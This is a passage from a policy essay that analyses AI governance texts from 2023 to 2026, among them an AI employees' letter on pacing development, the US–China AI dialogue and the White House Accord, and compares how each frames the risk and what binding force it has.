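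They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi regards this as the letter's great strength, because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign. Their comments confirm that they did disagree:

- John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.
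- Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.
- Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, compared the expected acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination.

Nate Soares, who had no such coalition to hold together, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's hacking incidents or human extinction. This ambiguity is a drawback for anyone trying to persuade a government, because an official who has heard only about hacking may offer a remedy only for hacking.

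The obvious nuclear parallel is the Franck Report, which a committee of only seven wrote in secret. The AI employees, by contrast, wrote in public with the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. In Sears's terms, the domestic actors who speak for humanity are in a much stronger position than they were in 1945, though they are still a minority of their profession. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn.

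Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI developers that they might soon have to slow down, but that none could do so alone without losing ground. In September, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps, which the news agency ANI summarized as independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This was the only step a company could take without waiting for its competitors, but two rivals had volunteered to admit outsiders, which neither Truman nor Stalin was willing to do first.

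### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced regular talks about AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so the dialogue isn't specifically about machines that could outthink humanity. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) notes that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term.

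Both versions include a promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits", but neither mentions extinction or any limit on development. Like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the channel may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding but does not restrict what either side builds.

Trump made the limits clear the day after the announcement, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called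 it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The next exchange with China was due by November. On 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share their methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned Americans to have no illusions about the differences between them and China.

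Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is a news aggregator, so the phrase should be treated cautiously. Bessent was more definite the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) both report his statement that people would always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff quotes him more fully as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

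The leaders exchanged views in November, but whether this was the promised exchange depends on what the two governments had promised. Their meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and also covered farm exports, Iran and oil shipments. That left too little time for specialists to compare their methods of testing AI, and the news reports of the summit do not describe a separate session for this. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that officials still had to settle the details of the alert channel, two months after announcing it.

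The agreement on military AI extends a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements would be hard to verify, since an inspector can count missiles but cannot easily see how much a general relies on a computer's advice. They are also easy to accept, because few commanders want a machine to start a war without them.

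Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is closer to the humanity-centred framing than anything in the Chinese plan of 2025. The same day, Trump told Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that people had to be very careful with its "bad elements". He then rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

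### What the texts have in common

Most of the texts combine parts of both framings:

| Text | Referent object | Threat | Remedy | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Humankind | AI | Reducing the risk | Nobody in particular |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Everyone | Misuse and loss of control | Research, summits and national rules | Governments and developers |
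| American plan, July 2025 | The United States and its allies | Rivals, and misuse of AI | Technological dominance | Federal agencies, companies and allies |
| Chinese plan, July 2025 | Humanity and sovereign states | Unequal access and unsafe AI | Cooperation through the United Nations | All countries, especially poorer ones |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Society at large | Uncontrolled acceleration | Tools for slowing down together | The American government |
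| US–China announcement, September 2026 | None named | Unspecified risks and incidents | Talks and an alert channel | The two governments |
| Trump's Shenzhen speech, November 2026 | Mainly the United States | "Bad elements" and foreign regulation | Careful management without global rules | Pacific leaders |

Only the extinction statement describes the danger purely in terms of humanity, and it proposes no remedy to test. The American plan is the most consistently state-centred. The Chinese plan protects both humanity and sovereignty, which works only as long as no one proposes a safeguard that requires China to give up some sovereignty. "Pacing the Frontier" proposes a humanity-centred remedy but asks one of the competing states to organize it, much as Bohr and Franck had turned to Roosevelt and Stimson, and no more suitable audience existed in either case.

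Reading texts this way has limits. When a statement is only one sentence long, its lack of a remedy is weak evidence of what its signatories wanted. A thirteen-point plan's failure to mention extinction is stronger evidence, because the officials who wrote it had room to include energy efficiency and cultural diversity.

### Words and binding measures

What governments and companies have actually bound themselves to do gives a clearer picture than the language:

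| Measure | Force | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company promises | The two companies |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six American companies |
| US–China alert channel | Agreement in principle | Nobody |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Agreement between leaders | Both armed forces |
| American restrictions on new models, 2026 | Binding | Anthropic and OpenAI |
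| American chip export controls | Binding | Chinese buyers and American sellers |

Both binding measures come from export controls, a tool of national security. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington was therefore discussing a shared danger with Beijing while trying to keep China behind, and only the policy aimed at China had legal force, which strongly supports Sears's argument.

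The restrictions on American models are harder to explain by a desire to win the AI race. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it, because officials found that it had similar capabilities. A government that wanted only to win would have been reluctant to take its own companies' best products off the market. However, the restrictions governed who could use the models, and the companies could presumably continue developing better ones. Keeping a powerful system away from foreigners may even preserve a lead. The episode shows that Washington can restrict its leading developers at short notice, but not whether it would do so for humanity's sake.

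It also counts against the idea that the Accord is weak because there is no world authority. The lack of one cannot explain why the American government asked six companies for voluntary promises, since it already has all the authority it needs over them. Other governments have used their authority to pass binding laws. Since August 2025 the European Union has legally required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes. These laws do not cap what anyone can build, but they go further than warnings. The American government's preference for promises has more to do with its policy goals, which in 2025 included discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws.

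The prediction of warnings without enforcement has held so far between countries. No text in the table gives anybody the right to inspect a foreign company or punish a foreign government. The American plan does recommend exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips. Officials want to use this verification to catch smugglers, but inspectors checking a joint limit on AI would need much the same information. The state-centred policy may therefore produce some of the equipment that "Pacing the Frontier" called for.

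The threat's distance in time explains the failure to act on it less well than it did in 2023. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, in support of the employees' letter, that many experts thought an explosive acceleration plausible within two years, which would fall inside Trump's term of office. If Trump believed them, he could not expect to leave the problem to a successor. His public remarks suggest that he does not believe them, since he treats the dangers as manageable defects in an overwhelmingly good technology. If so, the failure to act comes from disbelief, which the experts' shorter forecasts have not yet changed.

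Lock-in is harder to judge so early, but the American government is encouraging it. In 2025 the White House said that hospitals and other large institutions were adopting AI too slowly, and recommended a "try-first" culture. It also wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, so that they would not depend on a rival's technology. Hospitals that adopt AI and allies that buy these packages will have a reason to object if a later president decides to slow AI down.
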